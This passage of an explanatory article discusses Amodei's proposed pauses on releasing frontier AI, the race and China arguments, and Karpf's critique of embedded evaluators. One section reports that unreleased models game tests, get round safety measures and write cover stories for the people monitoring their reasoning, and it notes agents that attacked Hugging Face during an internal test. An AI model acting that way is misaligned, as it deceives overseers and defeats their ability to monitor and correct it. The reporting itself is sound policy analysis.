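| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 42 days | 84 days |
| 60 days (low end of the proposed law) | 180 days | 360 days |
| 90 days (high end) | 270 days | 540 days |

In September Amodei had written that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If there are six generations, as Häggström assumes, the voluntary wait would total far less than that. The legally required wait would total that much only at the high end of its range, and only if research nearly stopped. However, Amodei would let a qualified agency extend that wait substantially.

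Häggström thinks Anthropic should make the longer delays without waiting for anyone else or, better still, abandon the project. He holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. By late November, people who worry about AI were arguing over a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander opposed it, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised his arguments.

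The race argument helps explain their disagreement. A company that stops no longer makes its rivals hurry, but it gives up its chance of finishing first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic has a 40% chance of building AGI first and that its version would be five percentage points less likely to end in catastrophe than a rival's. Leaving aside Anthropic's influence on other companies, stopping would add 0.4 × 5 = 2 points of risk. It would therefore be worth doing only if Anthropic's presence adds more than two points by making everyone hurry. If its version would be only one point safer, the threshold falls to 0.4 points.

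Mowshowitz thinks that what Anthropic calls the "top" in its "race to the top" is still "woefully inadequate", which implies that the safety advantage is small. Supporters of SURA can also argue that a leading company giving up a trillion-dollar business out of fear might finally persuade governments to act. It might, but a president who had just dismissed a much milder request could also see it only as the loss of one critic.

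Amodei replied indirectly to Coxon's charge that Anthropic was trying to get there first. He wrote that the race to the top isn't a rush to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. As an example, he said that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice.

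Amodei also conceded that there was "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. He and Coxon therefore agree that leading has both effects, but disagree about whether the influence justifies the faster pace.

### Would China pull ahead?

On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters".

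Amodei agrees with much of this. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, and he thinks America has room to slow down somewhat. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed.

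Two of the longer, 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if research stopped completely during them, and four would use up a one-year lead. That is a serious problem for the proposal unless something also slows China down. Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips for this reason, and Lifland and colleagues expected an American slowdown to slow Chinese developers too.

The evidence on his third step, which would solve the problem more directly, is mixed. In the second essay he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report incidents. But in early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

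Bessent's argument also depends on the winner of the race being able to control what it builds, which Hubinger doubts. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, a country gains nothing by skipping safety work to build it first.

### Karpf's case against self-regulation

Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought people shouldn't rely on him. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

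Amodei could answer that he needs the money to stay at the frontier, where he thinks the safety research and the influence are. But a listed company's shareholders expect growth, and delays will be harder to defend when the share price falls.

Karpf's most detailed objection was to the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government requires them and can impose heavy penalties. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, since Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators who earned much less than Anthropic's employees would eventually apply for jobs there, and that the money to match those salaries would come from funders with a stake in the company. He thought the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting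 firm that audited Enron before its collapse, more than modern bank supervision. He also quoted another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority the evaluator METR has over it.

METR helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the findings were unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that outside evaluators can be useful without such authority. But OpenAI had already admitted the attack by then. An evaluator who finds something the company would rather hide is in a much weaker position.

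In the first essay, Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, so Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself was never quite fair. The charge fits the second essay even less well, because under its proposal government agencies would license the testers and could stop a company from training a model. But Karpf is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time until Congress passes such a law.

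### Models too powerful to release

Six days before Amodei's second essay, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. An unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years.

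Mills's sources gave two technical reasons for their alarm. Training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at passing them by cheating, even if that means getting round a safety measure. The most advanced models had also begun to hide their reasoning, or to write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Pachocki had warned in September that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable, but deliberate cover stories would be worse than anything he described. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

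The sources were anonymous, and people who are alarmed have more reason than others to talk to a reporter, so the report can't show how many employees agree. Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell only products built with them. That would keep the models away from criminals, but it would do less to prevent loss of control, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. It would also leave the most powerful AI with a few companies, whose researchers could keep using it to build stronger systems.

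OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Altman had recently called Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

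The pause Amodei announced the following week applies to general release, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's own researchers may use a new model for safety work from the first day and to help build its successor after 14 days.
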